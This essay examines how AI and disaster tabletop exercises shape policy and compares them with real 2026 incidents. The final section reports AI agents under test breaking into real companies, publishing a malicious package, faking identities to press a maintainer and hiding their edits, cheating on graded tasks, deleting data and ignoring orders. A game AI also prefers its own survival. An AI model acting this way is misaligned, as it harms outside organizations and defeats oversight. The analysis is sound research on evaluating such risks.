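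Money seems to have been a small part of it. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues disclose in the study's 2024 preprint that facilitators received a fixed fee for games with paying clients, that roughly half the games were unpaid, and that the Long Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future, provided the initial funding. The players' social circle may matter more. Groups found the game by word of mouth, and all five conference games were at events of the Effective Altruism movement, where many people worry about AI.

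The designers also concede that they left out important actors. Only big firms have teams, although the designers say start-ups were producing the best AI. A start-up can appear as a sudden shock, but nobody plays one. The designers tried other kinds of teams in early versions and found that those with neither advanced AI research nor the authority to govern it had little to do and rarely affected the outcome.

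That was a sensible reason to simplify the game, but it isn't evidence that such groups would matter little in reality. A trade union or a court will look powerless in a game where power comes from research projects and four scores. The insurer whose agent deletes court files doesn't appear in the game.

The designers also admit that they deliberately made AI progress faster than their own middle estimates, so that players would leave thinking it might be faster than they had expected. The faster pace also kept world politics familiar. Real progress turned out to be closer to the game's speed than to what the designers had privately expected.

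The game's fast timetable turned out to be accurate, so dismissing the game for it in 2020 would have been a mistake. But the designers chose that speed for its effect on players, so its accuracy was partly luck and doesn't make the rules about nationalization or safety any more reliable. Few readers of a press summary will learn this. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) said that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition, but the designers wanted to raise the alarm, so their game is weak evidence that it is justified.

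### Rolling dice for the AI's goals

Intelligence Rising has no player for the AI, but in the exercise run by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, someone plays the AI and dice determine its goals. The group has run the exercise more than 30 times, according to its *About Us* page. It takes four hours with 8 to 14 people, and past players include researchers at AI companies, congressional staff and journalists.

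The exercise starts in April 2027, in the scenario from the group's forecast, *AI 2027*. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human, and China has stolen a copy. The group starts there because it considers this the last point at which its forecast is anywhere near robust. The choice is well reasoned, but it means the exercise assumes the race and the theft from the start.

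*A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes an afternoon Steven Adler spent playing the AI in a simulation. The dozen or so players included a president, a chief of staff and one man who represented the whole AI safety community. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and the AI's abilities grew at the pace that *AI 2027* predicts. That forecast leads to superhuman AI by the end of 2027, which helps explain why most runs of the exercise end with superintelligence.

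Adler began by rolling dice for the AI's values, which could match what people want, conflict with it, or be a mixture. Adler's AI wasn't evil, but it would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity if the two conflicted.

Drawing the AI's goals by lot is a good idea because it keeps the facilitator from making the AI a villain every time and lets the organizers see, over several games, how people cope with different kinds of AI. But someone still writes the list of goals and sets the odds. If four of a die's six faces stood for dangerous goals, about 20 of 30 games would have a dangerous AI, and that figure would not be evidence about real AI systems. Anyone who reports how often the AI takes over should also report the odds of it having a dangerous goal.

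Someone also has to decide how clever the AI is. Adler notes that a superintelligence would make better plans than Adler could, so someone has to make a ruling to cover the gap between the player's ability and the character's. In another run of the exercise, AIs gained a lot of power by persuading the people they advised, and one player doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as they are in these games. This matters because the organizers' assumptions largely determine how well persuasion works.

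### Changing which government is alarmed

The same player had taken part in two variants with different role briefings, which tell players who they are and what they want. In one, the American leadership was far more worried about AI, and more competent, than the player expected in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

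In the other variant, "Optimal China", China's government was the worried and competent one, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance of AI unacceptable. The AIs won easily this time.

The player argues that the United States has more computing power and influence and will probably win the race if talks fail, so China has reason to accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. China has little to offer if it is worried and the United States isn't. This is a good argument, and people can examine it without playing, for instance by comparing the two countries' chip supplies.

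The two games add little evidence that the briefing mattered, because each result comes from a single play. If humans won half of all games regardless of the briefing, this pair of results would still occur one time in four. The AI's goals may also have differed, since players draw them again for each game. In the game that humanity lost, the AI was very power-seeking, and the American companies' safety tests missed this.

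Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, thought China could have played more aggressively and pushed for an early deal. The starting date may also have hurt China, because the game began about nine months before superintelligence, leaving little time to negotiate a treaty from a weak position. The same China might have won if the game had started two years earlier.

### A scenario that feeds its own exercise

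The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* says that about 25 tabletop exercises informed its scenario. Its main authors work at the organization that runs the exercise, and a member of the team facilitated Adler's game. Players' ideas helped shape the forecast, and the forecast now sets the starting point and the pace for new players. A game that ends much as *AI 2027* does is therefore weak support for the forecast. The animal advocates in Warsaw likewise got the race between America and China from the forecast.

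Several of the group's practices work against this circularity. It wrote the scenario one period at a time until it reached an ending, then threw it away and started again, and it says it wasn't aiming at any particular ending. More than 100 people gave feedback. The group also offers $100 to anyone who finds an error and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. An alternative scenario would probably help more than another 25 runs, because it could give players a different starting world.

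In July 2026, the AI Futures Project moved from predicting to recommending. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and companies make their AI research public. The group lists tabletop exercises among the sources for this plan too.

The group argues that most AI policy proposals fail when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed. Admirably, it applied this test to its own plan first. However, the variant that humanity easily won resembled this plan, and its role briefing specified a competent American government that wanted a pause. A win under those conditions suggests that the plan might work if Washington adopted it. It doesn't help answer the harder question of whether Washington would adopt it, because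 the briefing assumed a willing government.

### When AI models play

Organizers can also let AI models take the roles, which makes it much cheaper to play the same game again with one rule changed. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) tried this with a crisis between Red and Blue, two invented nuclear powers with a long-standing border dispute. They expected escalation because earlier research had found a lot of it. In Kenneth Payne's simulations, for example, AI players used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, 95 percent of the time.

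League and Dawson varied the set-up in two steps:

| Set-up | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Both sides choose their own aims | No war, though there were nuclear demonstrations |
| Red gets new tactical nuclear weapons | No war and no demonstrations |
| Red gets an explicit objective: settle the dispute on its terms | Nuclear weapons used |

An instruction to win made the AI players more aggressive, but extra weapons did not. League and Dawson therefore suggest that escalation comes from the objectives in the game rather than the model's disposition. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie had blamed the training data, which they think contains far more writing about coercion and nuclear strategy than about calming a crisis.

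League and Dawson say their tests can't settle this because they ran each set-up only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Their players had no assigned goals at first, and they could describe any move, while Payne's chose from a menu. Either difference could explain the peaceful games. A menu that lists a nuclear strike next to a protest note may make the strike look like a normal option.

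We can still learn something from a few runs. If the true rate of nuclear use in their first set-up had been 95 percent, the probability of even three peaceful games in a row would have been 0.05³, or about one in 8,000. So Payne's figure almost certainly doesn't apply to every game with AI players. But a rate of 30 percent, which would still make an adviser unsafe, would produce three peaceful games in a row about 34 percent of the time (0.7³).

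The model and the set-up can also both be responsible for the escalation. Red's objective didn't require nuclear weapons, and a different model might have sought a negotiated settlement on favorable terms. Comparing objectives shows what triggered the escalation, but researchers have to give several models the same objective to learn about the model's disposition.

If the objective is the main cause, that is not very reassuring. Officials who use an AI adviser in a real crisis will have an objective too, and "settle this on our terms" is a fairly ordinary one for a government. The peaceful games, in which the AI players set their own agendas, may therefore be less realistic.

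AI players confidently make things up, especially over long games. League and Dawson also warn that human wargames push players toward action, and that a player's background and mood affect the result in ways that are hard to control. They want wargamers to work more like experimental scientists, with control games and enough runs for statistical analysis.

A first experiment could test every combination of three choices: an assigned objective or none, a menu of moves or free moves, and one of two models. That makes eight versions of the game, and fifty runs of each would come to 400 games, more than nine times as many as the Intelligence Rising facilitators played in four years.

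## How findings become priorities: evidence from disaster planning

Four hundred runs of a wargame can show how much a rule matters inside the game, but not whether a real crisis would resemble the game. Disaster planners have sometimes found out, because the event they rehearsed, or a similar one, later happened. Britain held exercises on influenza and on a coronavirus in 2016, four years before Covid-19. Louisiana held one on a fictional hurricane, Pam, in 2004, thirteen months before Katrina.

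If a disaster still catches people unprepared after an exercise, the scenario's author may have picked the wrong event or got important details wrong. The exercise may also have produced a sound finding that nobody acted on. A better scenario would fix the first two problems, but it wouldn't make officials act on the findings.

### The reasonable worst case

British risk planners group emergencies into types and write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each. The scenario is supposed to be challenging but plausible. It has to be likely enough to pass a threshold and represent the consequences of that type of emergency. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) explains how this worked for infectious diseases. It is the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, a retired judge.

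Before Covid-19 the government used only two such scenarios for human disease. In the 2019 version, the first was an influenza pandemic that made half the population ill and killed 820,000 people. The second was an outbreak of some other new disease, which killed 200 people and harmed another 2,000. Neither scenario covered a pandemic of any disease other than influenza.

Influenza was a sensible choice. It had caused three pandemics in the twentieth century, so officials put the chance of another at 3 percent a year, or about 26 percent over a decade (1 − 0.97¹⁰). Experts across the Western world considered it the greatest threat of its kind, and Hallett thinks it still is.

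The weak scenario was the smaller one, which the health department based on SARS, a coronavirus that reached many countries in 2002 and 2003 but caused only one confirmed case in Britain. In 2013 the government's expert committee on dangerous pathogens had called another new disease likely, but said it could not estimate the impact. Officials settled on a small outbreak anyway. Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit that wrote the risk assessments, told the inquiry that the unit didn't have the capacity to plan for several kinds of pandemic. Officials said "ready for flu, ready for anything", hoping that plans for influenza would also work for other pandemics.

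The influenza scenario also left out government measures to slow the virus, because their effect would be hard to predict. That is a fair reason in statistical terms, but planners who take 820,000 deaths as given will mostly plan for hospital beds and mortuaries. The 2011 national influenza strategy aimed to "cope with" as many as 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks.

### Cygnus begins in week seven

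Exercise Cygnus tested these plans from October 18 to 20, 2016. More than 950 people took part, from 13 government departments, the health services, eight of England's local emergency partnerships and several prisons. Most worked from their usual offices and talked by phone and email, while ministers and officials held four simulated meetings of the national crisis committee. Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020) contains the exercise report, which the government had not intended to publish.

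The people who designed Exercise Cygnus worked for the institutions it tested. The Department of Health commissioned the exercise, and its staff designed it with Public Health England, an agency of the same department. A group from those two bodies and the National Health Service agreed the modelling assumptions. Even so, the main conclusion of the Exercise Cygnus report was that Britain's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Some plans were out of date and others did not exist. Local officials doubted that care homes and other social care services could take the patients whom hospitals planned to send them. The report also criticized the exercise itself for relying on unsubstantiated assumptions about how the public would react.

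The authors' influence is clearer in what they decided before play began. The exercise opened in the seventh week of the British response, when the virus had already spread throughout the country. In the scenario, health officials had stopped giving preventive treatment to patients' households three weeks earlier, and the government was advising schools to stay open. The scientific advisory group for emergencies did not meet during play. The exercise would have had to start about two months earlier for participants to have a chance of stopping the epidemic.

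The Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A* (2020) acknowledges that the government had not designed Cygnus to consider other pandemics or ways to prevent widespread transmission. This explains why such a large exercise produced so little guidance on the main decision of March 2020, whether to order people to stay at home.

### Alice and the fifty cases

Eight months before Cygnus, a much smaller exercise, Alice, dealt with a coronavirus. Sally Davies, then England's Chief Medical Officer, told participants in a letter later released by the Welsh Government (2022) that she had commissioned it because of an outbreak in South Korea of MERS, a deadly relative of SARS. Planners rated the risk to British residents as very low but thought the impact could be large enough to justify a day's work. Authors who reject scenarios as too unlikely could also consider how large the impact might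 be.

Public Health England's *The report on Exercise Alice* (2016) describes a tabletop exercise for 32 people. In the scenario, sixty pilgrims return from Saudi Arabia apparently healthy, and ten days later three of them go to different hospitals with flu-like symptoms. The outbreak grows to 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts.

The players identified many of the measures Britain would need four years later. They wanted to know how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people, discussed putting contacts in hotels, and argued about whether the law allowed officials to hold anyone there. They couldn't agree on whether isolation should be voluntary, so they asked for a plan comparing the options. They also asked for a briefing on South Korea and a way to scale up a laboratory test. All three requests were among the 12 actions in the report.

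The small scale of the outbreak limited the answers, though. One practical suggestion was that contacts could stay at home and speak to health protection staff every day. A few dozen people could reasonably call 650 contacts a day, but at the same 13 contacts per case, 100,000 cases would mean 1.3 million daily conversations. With more cases in the scenario, the players would have had to look for another method, or at least work out how many staff this one needed.

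### What became of the recommendations

According to Hallett, the Department of Health was responsible for allocating Alice's 12 actions but did not assign them to anyone. Its top civil servant, Christopher Wormald, told the inquiry that officials had partly pursued some of them. They never completed the South Korea briefing or the quarantine plan. The association that represents local councils did not learn of Alice until 2022.

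Cygnus got more attention from ministers and lost it more gradually. At a meeting in February 2017, a committee of the National Security Council asked officials to consider keeping non-essential workers at home, pandemics with different characteristics, and more radical ways of controlling transmission. These ideas went beyond what Cygnus had tested, so ministers could think beyond the scenario once the exercise was over. But when officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to do the work, they left all three out of its plan. The ministers did not discuss the exercise's main conclusion, that the country was not ready.

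The board then did not meet for a year from November 2018, as staff moved to preparing for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union. Hallett doubts it would have finished on time anyway. The board did produce a draft emergency law and some work on managing deaths. By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus were still incomplete.

A few months later the health department stated that actions on all 22 "have been taken forward". Both statements can be true, because an action counts as taken forward once somebody puts it on an agenda. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him. Giving a recommendation to a committee can make it less urgent for everyone else, even if the committee never completes it.

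Scotland had completed more of the 22 recommendations, with eight still incomplete when the pandemic struck. The two counts may use different standards, but Scottish and British officials were working from the same exercise, so any real difference arose after its author had finished.

### Was it the wrong pandemic?

Hallett concluded that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic". She accepted that planning for influenza was rational, but said it was a fundamental error to have no scenario for a pandemic of another disease. Hancock thought failing to plan to stop a virus was a much bigger mistake than picking influenza. He had been responsible for the strategy for 18 months before Covid-19, so he had reason to blame a doctrine he had inherited. But his predecessor Jeremy Hunt agreed, and Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer during the pandemic, said he half agreed.

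Going through the gaps of early 2020 one at a time supports Hancock's view more than the phrase "wrong pandemic" suggests:

| What Britain lacked | What the exercises had done | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing and tracing for a whole population | Alice had 650 contacts to trace | Wrong detail: outbreak too small |
| Plans to suppress an epidemic | Cygnus started in week seven | Wrong detail: started too late |
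| A plan for quarantine | Alice's players asked for one | Ignored finding |
| Spare capacity in social care | Local officials in Cygnus warned about it | Ignored finding |
| Plans for the people most at risk | Two experts found no mention of their particular needs in 12 exercises | Left out of the scenarios |

The choice of influenza does not by itself explain any of these gaps. An influenza exercise that began in week one could have tested border controls and isolation, and one that included care home managers as players could have covered the people most at risk. Influenza plans would still have missed some features of Covid-19, but a coronavirus version of Cygnus that also began in week seven would have been little better than the original.

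Hallett judged the exercises after Covid-19, when it was easier to see which of their many findings mattered. But a coronavirus pandemic was already conceivable before then. The World Health Organization put SARS and MERS on its list of priorities for urgent research in 2017, and in 2018 it added "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown disease. Hallett also points out that nobody in the health department or Public Health England compared Alice and Cygnus and asked how Britain would slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic. Doing so would have taken much less work than running a third exercise.

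South Korea did better with much the same information. After its MERS outbreak, it built up isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. But a finance ministry is probably easier to persuade after a real outbreak than after a simulated one.

### Does Exercise Pegasus answer the criticism?

Hallett recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, covering a pandemic from the first outbreak through multiple waves over several years. Britain held Exercise Pegasus in autumn 2025. *Infectious Diseases* (Dalton, 2025), a health minister's written answer to Parliament, describes it as the largest pandemic simulation in the country's history.

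In the scenario, a new enterovirus spreads from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. According to a government statement to lawmakers, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the three main days of play, September 18, October 9 and October 30, covered the disease's emergence, its containment and the mitigation of its effects. The government planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for 2026.

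The design addresses the complaint about influenza and, more importantly, the one about starting too late. It included a containment phase, so players could discuss how to stop the virus before discussing how to manage the deaths. But Pegasus still covered only one disease. The government expects its lessons to apply to a range of diseases and modes of transmission. Earlier governments believed roughly the same about influenza. The lessons may apply better this time, since a test of contact tracing is useful for many infections. The simplest way to find out would be to use a very different disease in the next exercise, due by 2028 under Hallett's timetable.

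The findings have reached policy faster than those of Cygnus did. The government used early results in a new pandemic strategy, published on March 25, 2026, according to *Pandemic Preparedness strategy published* (2026), a notice from ADPH, the association of public health directors. The new strategy replaced the 2011 influenza strategy. The full report was due in winter 2026. Hallett wanted reports within three months of an exercise ending, so the report's due date is late if the exercise ended in October 2025, but close to the deadline if it ended with the recovery phase.

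### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

Louisiana officials had sought federal money since 1999 to plan for a catastrophic hurricane in New Orleans, and the money came in 2004. A state official told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that FEMA hired a contractor, IEM, to support the work. That July, more than 300 people met in Baton Rouge for a five-day workshop built around a fictional storm.

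Nobody can say that the authors of Hurricane Pam chose the wrong event. In FEMA's *Hurricane Pam Exercise Concludes* (2004), the agency describes winds of 120 miles an hour, up to 20 inches of rain and a storm surge that topped the levees around New Orleans. Katrina flooded the city on August 29, 2005. The details matched unevenly:

| | Pam | Katrina |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Levees | Water flows over the top | Levees gave way |
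| Long-term displacement | More than a million people in Louisiana | More than a million on the Gulf Coast, most of them from Louisiana |
| Evacuation | A much lower rate than in Katrina | About 80 percent |
| Deaths | More than 60,000 | Fewer than 2,000 |

Madhu Beriwal, whose company designed the scenario, made several of these comparisons herself. Beriwal (2005) attributes most of the gap in deaths to the evacuation, but that can't be the whole explanation. If 80 percent of people left before Katrina, 20 percent stayed. Even if nobody had left before Pam, only five times as many people would have been in the flood's path, but the scenario had at least 30 times as many deaths. Unless the people who left were also those in the greatest danger, the scenario's death rate for those who stayed must have been too high.

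An exaggerated death toll does limited harm in an exercise about rescue and shelter, because it mostly leads players to ask for more boats. A wrong assumption about the levees can do more harm. Water flowing over an intact levee stops once the surge drops, but if the levee breaks, water keeps coming until engineers close the gap or the levels even out. According to CBS News coverage after Katrina, the Pam report described water surging over the levees and drainage pumps out of action for up to six months. *Hurricane Pam Exercise*, an online history, states that the scenario did not anticipate levee failure. Players therefore had little reason to plan for closing a breach or to ask whether the levees were badly built.

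The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, which had designed and built much of the levee system, was among the agencies that supplied weather and damage data for the scenario. There is no sign that it steered the authors away from a levee collapse, but an organization is in a poor position to suggest that its own work might fail. The same applies to an AI company asked to supply the technical facts for an exercise about its own agents.

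The organizers also largely left out evacuation before the storm. At a 2006 U.S. Senate hearing (*Senate Hearing 109-403*), senators asked how that had happened and whether the omission had led FEMA to believe that Louisiana had evacuation under control. An 80 percent evacuation is impressive, but nobody had a chance during the exercise to work out how the other 20 percent would leave.

Pam also produced ideas that people used. Beriwal lists temporary medical staging areas and "lily-pad" operations, in which rescuers drop people on nearby dry ground so that others can take them further. She had an interest in saying so, but the ideas are specific enough to check. The plan that the workshop was meant to produce was still unfinished when Katrina arrived. Louisiana had waited about five years for the money and then had thirteen months to use the findings, so it is fairer to say that much of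 the plan came too late than that it was ignored.

### Do exercises improve preparedness?

Agboola and colleagues found a link between frequent exercises and better preparedness, but Hallett's evidence is less encouraging. British authorities held many exercises between 2003 and 2018 and repeatedly found the same weaknesses in testing, isolation, border controls and hospital capacity. She concluded that the exercise reports did not materially improve preparedness and had become an end in themselves.

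This is a judgment about one country and one pandemic, with no comparison group. If Cygnus had never been run, Britain might have entered 2020 without even a draft emergency law. Hallett clearly thinks exercises have some use, since she wants more of them.

Participants' own ratings are much less helpful. After Alice, 21 of the 32 players returned a feedback form, and all 21 agreed that the exercise had achieved its aim and highlighted important areas for development. After Cygnus, 93 percent agreed that it had generated important issues and lessons. Yet most of the main recommendations from the two exercises were not carried out. A form that players fill in on the day can measure whether they had a useful discussion, but not whether anyone will act on the recommendations, for example by writing the quarantine plan.

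Cygnus offers a better test because only eight of the 42 local emergency partnerships took part. Researchers could check whether those eight were more likely than the other 34 to have a working plan in March 2020 for patients leaving hospital for care homes. The eight may have been keener to begin with, so it would help to match them with partnerships that had similar plans in 2015. For a future exercise, organizers could choose participants at random from the volunteers.

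### Lawmakers defend the ports

On July 21, 2026, members of two committees of the US House of Representatives played a wargame about AI and cyberattacks. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, designed and ran it. According to its *Opening Remarks* (2026), CSIS paid for the event from general donations. Nothing like the scenario has happened yet, so nobody can say whether CSIS chose the right event, but we can see what it fixed in advance.

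CSIS's *Red Kraken* is the designers' own account of their exercise. In the scenario, set in summer 2027, China effectively quarantines Taiwan and prepares cyberattacks on the American transport networks that would carry troops and supplies. Lawmakers from both parties played the US government, and Red Kraken, an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, played the Chinese government. According to the event's announcement, China in the scenario had also obtained AI as capable as Mythos, an Anthropic model that is especially good at finding software flaws.

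Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five concerned AI or data, such as logistics software and prompt injection. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent. Over three moves, the lawmakers spread their defenses widely. Red Kraken first hit the West Coast ports, causing disruptions of three to five days, and later attacked logistics software, which the lawmakers had left undefended.

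CSIS concludes that an adaptive attacker will find the weak spots, but the rules of its game make that result very hard to avoid. Suppose each side had 20 tokens and Red Kraken could see where the defenders had put theirs. Red Kraken could place all 20 on one target, so to be sure of losing none, the defenders would need at least 18 on each of the ten targets, or 180 tokens, nine times what they have. Real defenders face something like this problem, and the game is a good way to make a lawmaker feel it. But the game doesn't show how bad the problem is, because its designers chose the number of targets and the winning margin.

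The scenario also required an enemy, and the board had no way to represent an American logistics agent that misroutes cargo by itself. CSIS opens its account with an incident from the same month, in which OpenAI models undergoing a cyber test got onto the internet and, with no foreign government involved, broke into another company's systems to finish the test.

Reporters had to leave before play started, so participants' reactions are known mainly through Michael McCaul, the Republican who led the lawmakers' side. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026), he said afterwards that Taiwan was badly prepared, that the United States should look at including cyber weapons in military sales to allies, and that he wasn't sure the Pentagon was making full use of AI agents like the one he had played against.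 He also called for a decisive American lead in AI. But before play began, he had warned reporters that China was only three to five months behind and that Mythos would be destructive in the wrong hands. His alarm about China therefore didn't come from the game, though the idea about military sales may have.

CSIS recommends that Congress fund more games with AI opponents and work with "nonpartisan think tanks like CSIS" to test bills in them. This may be a good idea, but it is also what CSIS offers, much as Canary Trap's scenarios led to its own services. CSIS also wants Congress to pass several cybersecurity bills. At least one dates from June 2026, the month before the exercise, so its passage would not by itself show that the game had any influence. Neither CSIS nor the House committee names a law or budget that changed because of the game.

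One of CSIS's recommendations is that federal agencies map the commercial software, cloud providers and AI systems on which military transport relies. The map would be just as useful if the scenario never came true and a faulty update caused the disruption instead, and an agency can start on it without another wargame. As with Alice's quarantine plan, the first thing to check is whether anyone has the job of producing it.

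## Comparing imagined risks with what AI agents have done

On July 21, 2026, the day American lawmakers took part in a CSIS exercise about defending US ports against a fictional Chinese agent, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company during a test. Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta, Google and a British government institute reported similar incidents. These incidents, along with more ordinary failures, make it possible to check AI exercises against real events, as Hallett did for pandemics. The published exercises covered people misusing AI but mostly left out agents making mistakes, and none seems to have included a break-in that started with a safety test.

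### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models can hack by giving them challenges on simulated networks. In July 2026, it was comparing two of these networks, using seven models and 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unapproved actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the 19 were part of one long effort by a single agent, so they are not 19 separate cases.

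That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent also posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

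AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full abilities. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. Errors in the instructions led some agents to believe they couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its limits, but others misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. AISI had no system for monitoring the runs live. A general security alert flagged the activity on July 28, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

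AISI found no resulting harm, though a few actions had limited real effects. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure environment. AISI admits that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being careful. It also doesn't yet know when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

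It seems unlikely that this was a stunt to show off how powerful the developers' new tools were, though Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators suspected one. AISI sells no models, and much of its account is about its own mistakes.

### Four break-ins by Claude

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude had attacked real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes these as three incidents because four of the runs hit the same company. A later search found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

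All four happened in hacking exercises built by an outside testing company, Irregular. In each exercise, Claude had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside systems installed it in about an hour, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
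- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model couldn't reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realized the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abort its task and couldn't.

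In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, where alignment means how well a model's behavior matches what its developer intends. Anthropic said the models believed they were in a simulation and arguably had reason to. In September, after a longer investigation, it withdrew that reading and also blamed two kinds of misalignment: the models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue the task, and they pursued the task recklessly.

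The most persuasive evidence for the change concerns Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each result from the run on its own, and the copies judged 79 percent of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognized signs of a real system in about 1 percent of its actions. The researchers also replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the internet was real. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility more often but continued at about the same rate. It abandoned that line of attack only when they inserted a statement that the system was live.

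Mythos 5 and the internal research model behaved badly in the real world, and either believed they were in a test or claimed to. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. People usually worry instead that a model will recognize a contrived test and behave unusually well.

The two explanations are compatible, since Anthropic still thinks none of this would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. But they would lead to different exercises. An author working from the July account would write about a badly configured network, and the players would recommend better checks on testing companies. If the author used the September account, the players would also have to discuss whether the model was fit to release. Here one company changed its own account within two months, unlike in the Cathedral dispute, where two companies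 gave rival accounts of one break-in.

Anthropic concedes that its pre-release testing did not anticipate these incidents. It had never run a hacking exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the exercise's limits. People who write tests for models can miss the important case as easily as people who write scenarios for officials.

### OpenAI, Meta and Google

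OpenAI's incident had a different cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's agents got around controls meant to keep them offline, mainly to look up answers to a hacking test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Most of the agents already had the right answer from cheating, but they kept going because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check their method.

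The agents ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and obtained limited private data. They also copied some private test material into a public dataset. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. The company later found that the incident had reached more outside organizations than OpenAI first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

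The Meta and Google cases look more like Anthropic's. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave a Meta model internet access, and that the model then exploited a weakness in another company's systems and reportedly made changes there. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Google said the model had treated the systems as part of its test and stopped in each case once it identified them as real. Google mentioned no damage.

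Irregular attributed both cases to the same problem that caused Anthropic's. Eight break-ins (four by Claude, three by Gemini and one by Meta's model) therefore seem to come from one kind of mistake at one company, which makes them weak evidence about how often tests reach real systems. They are better evidence about how the models behave, since systems from three developers attacked real companies once the mistake made it possible.

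### Ordinary failures and deliberate misuse

Agents also fail in everyday work. At Meta, an engineer asked an internal agent to analyze a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted a reply on its own. The advice was wrong, and acting on it exposed company and user data for almost two hours to employees who didn't have permission to see it, according to Bonifield, a reporter for The Verge. Meta said nobody had mishandled user data.

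Other agents have destroyed data, such as the company databases and emails described in reports that Bisconti and colleagues used. Agents also cheat within the company that develops them. OpenAI describes one that was supposed to recreate a program but instead found the original, copied it and earned a high score. The harm is that the developer rewards the model for a skill it doesn't have.

The largest collection of such cases covers agents that acted against their users' direct orders. Researchers documented nearly 700 between October 2025 and March 2026, and reports rose fivefold over that period, according to TBS Graduates' *AI systems increasingly ignore human instructions*. Reports could rise that much without agents becoming more disobedient, because people may also have been using more agents. If they were using ten times as many by March, the rate per agent would have halved.

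Other harms come from people who deliberately misuse AI agents. In November 2025, Anthropic said it had stopped the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, *Fortune*, 2025). SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which a suspected criminal used a group of agents to compromise thousands of login credentials in under six hours.

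### Scoring the exercises

A type of event counts as anticipated if a single earlier exercise included both the same cause (what set off the harm) and the same act (what the agent then did). It counts as partly anticipated if an exercise included only one of these, and as absent if none included either. The comparison covers only exercises that have a published account and predate the event, which excludes horizon scans and anything a government or company kept private.

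The candidates are the exercises from earlier sections, plus two that the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, ran in April and June 2025.

| What happened | When | Closest earlier exercise | Same cause? | Same act? | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People used AI agents to break into organizations | November 2025, September 2026 | Ottawa workshop, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Anticipated |
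| Agents under test broke into outside companies | January–July 2026 | Robot Insurgency, 2025 | No | Yes | Partly anticipated |
| An agent under test tried to deceive outsiders | July 2026 | None found | No | No | Absent |
| Agents cheated on their tasks | 2026 | None found | No | No | Absent |
| Agents deleted data by mistake | Reported by 2026 | None found | No | No | Absent |
| An agent's wrong advice exposed data | 2026 | None found | No | No | Absent |
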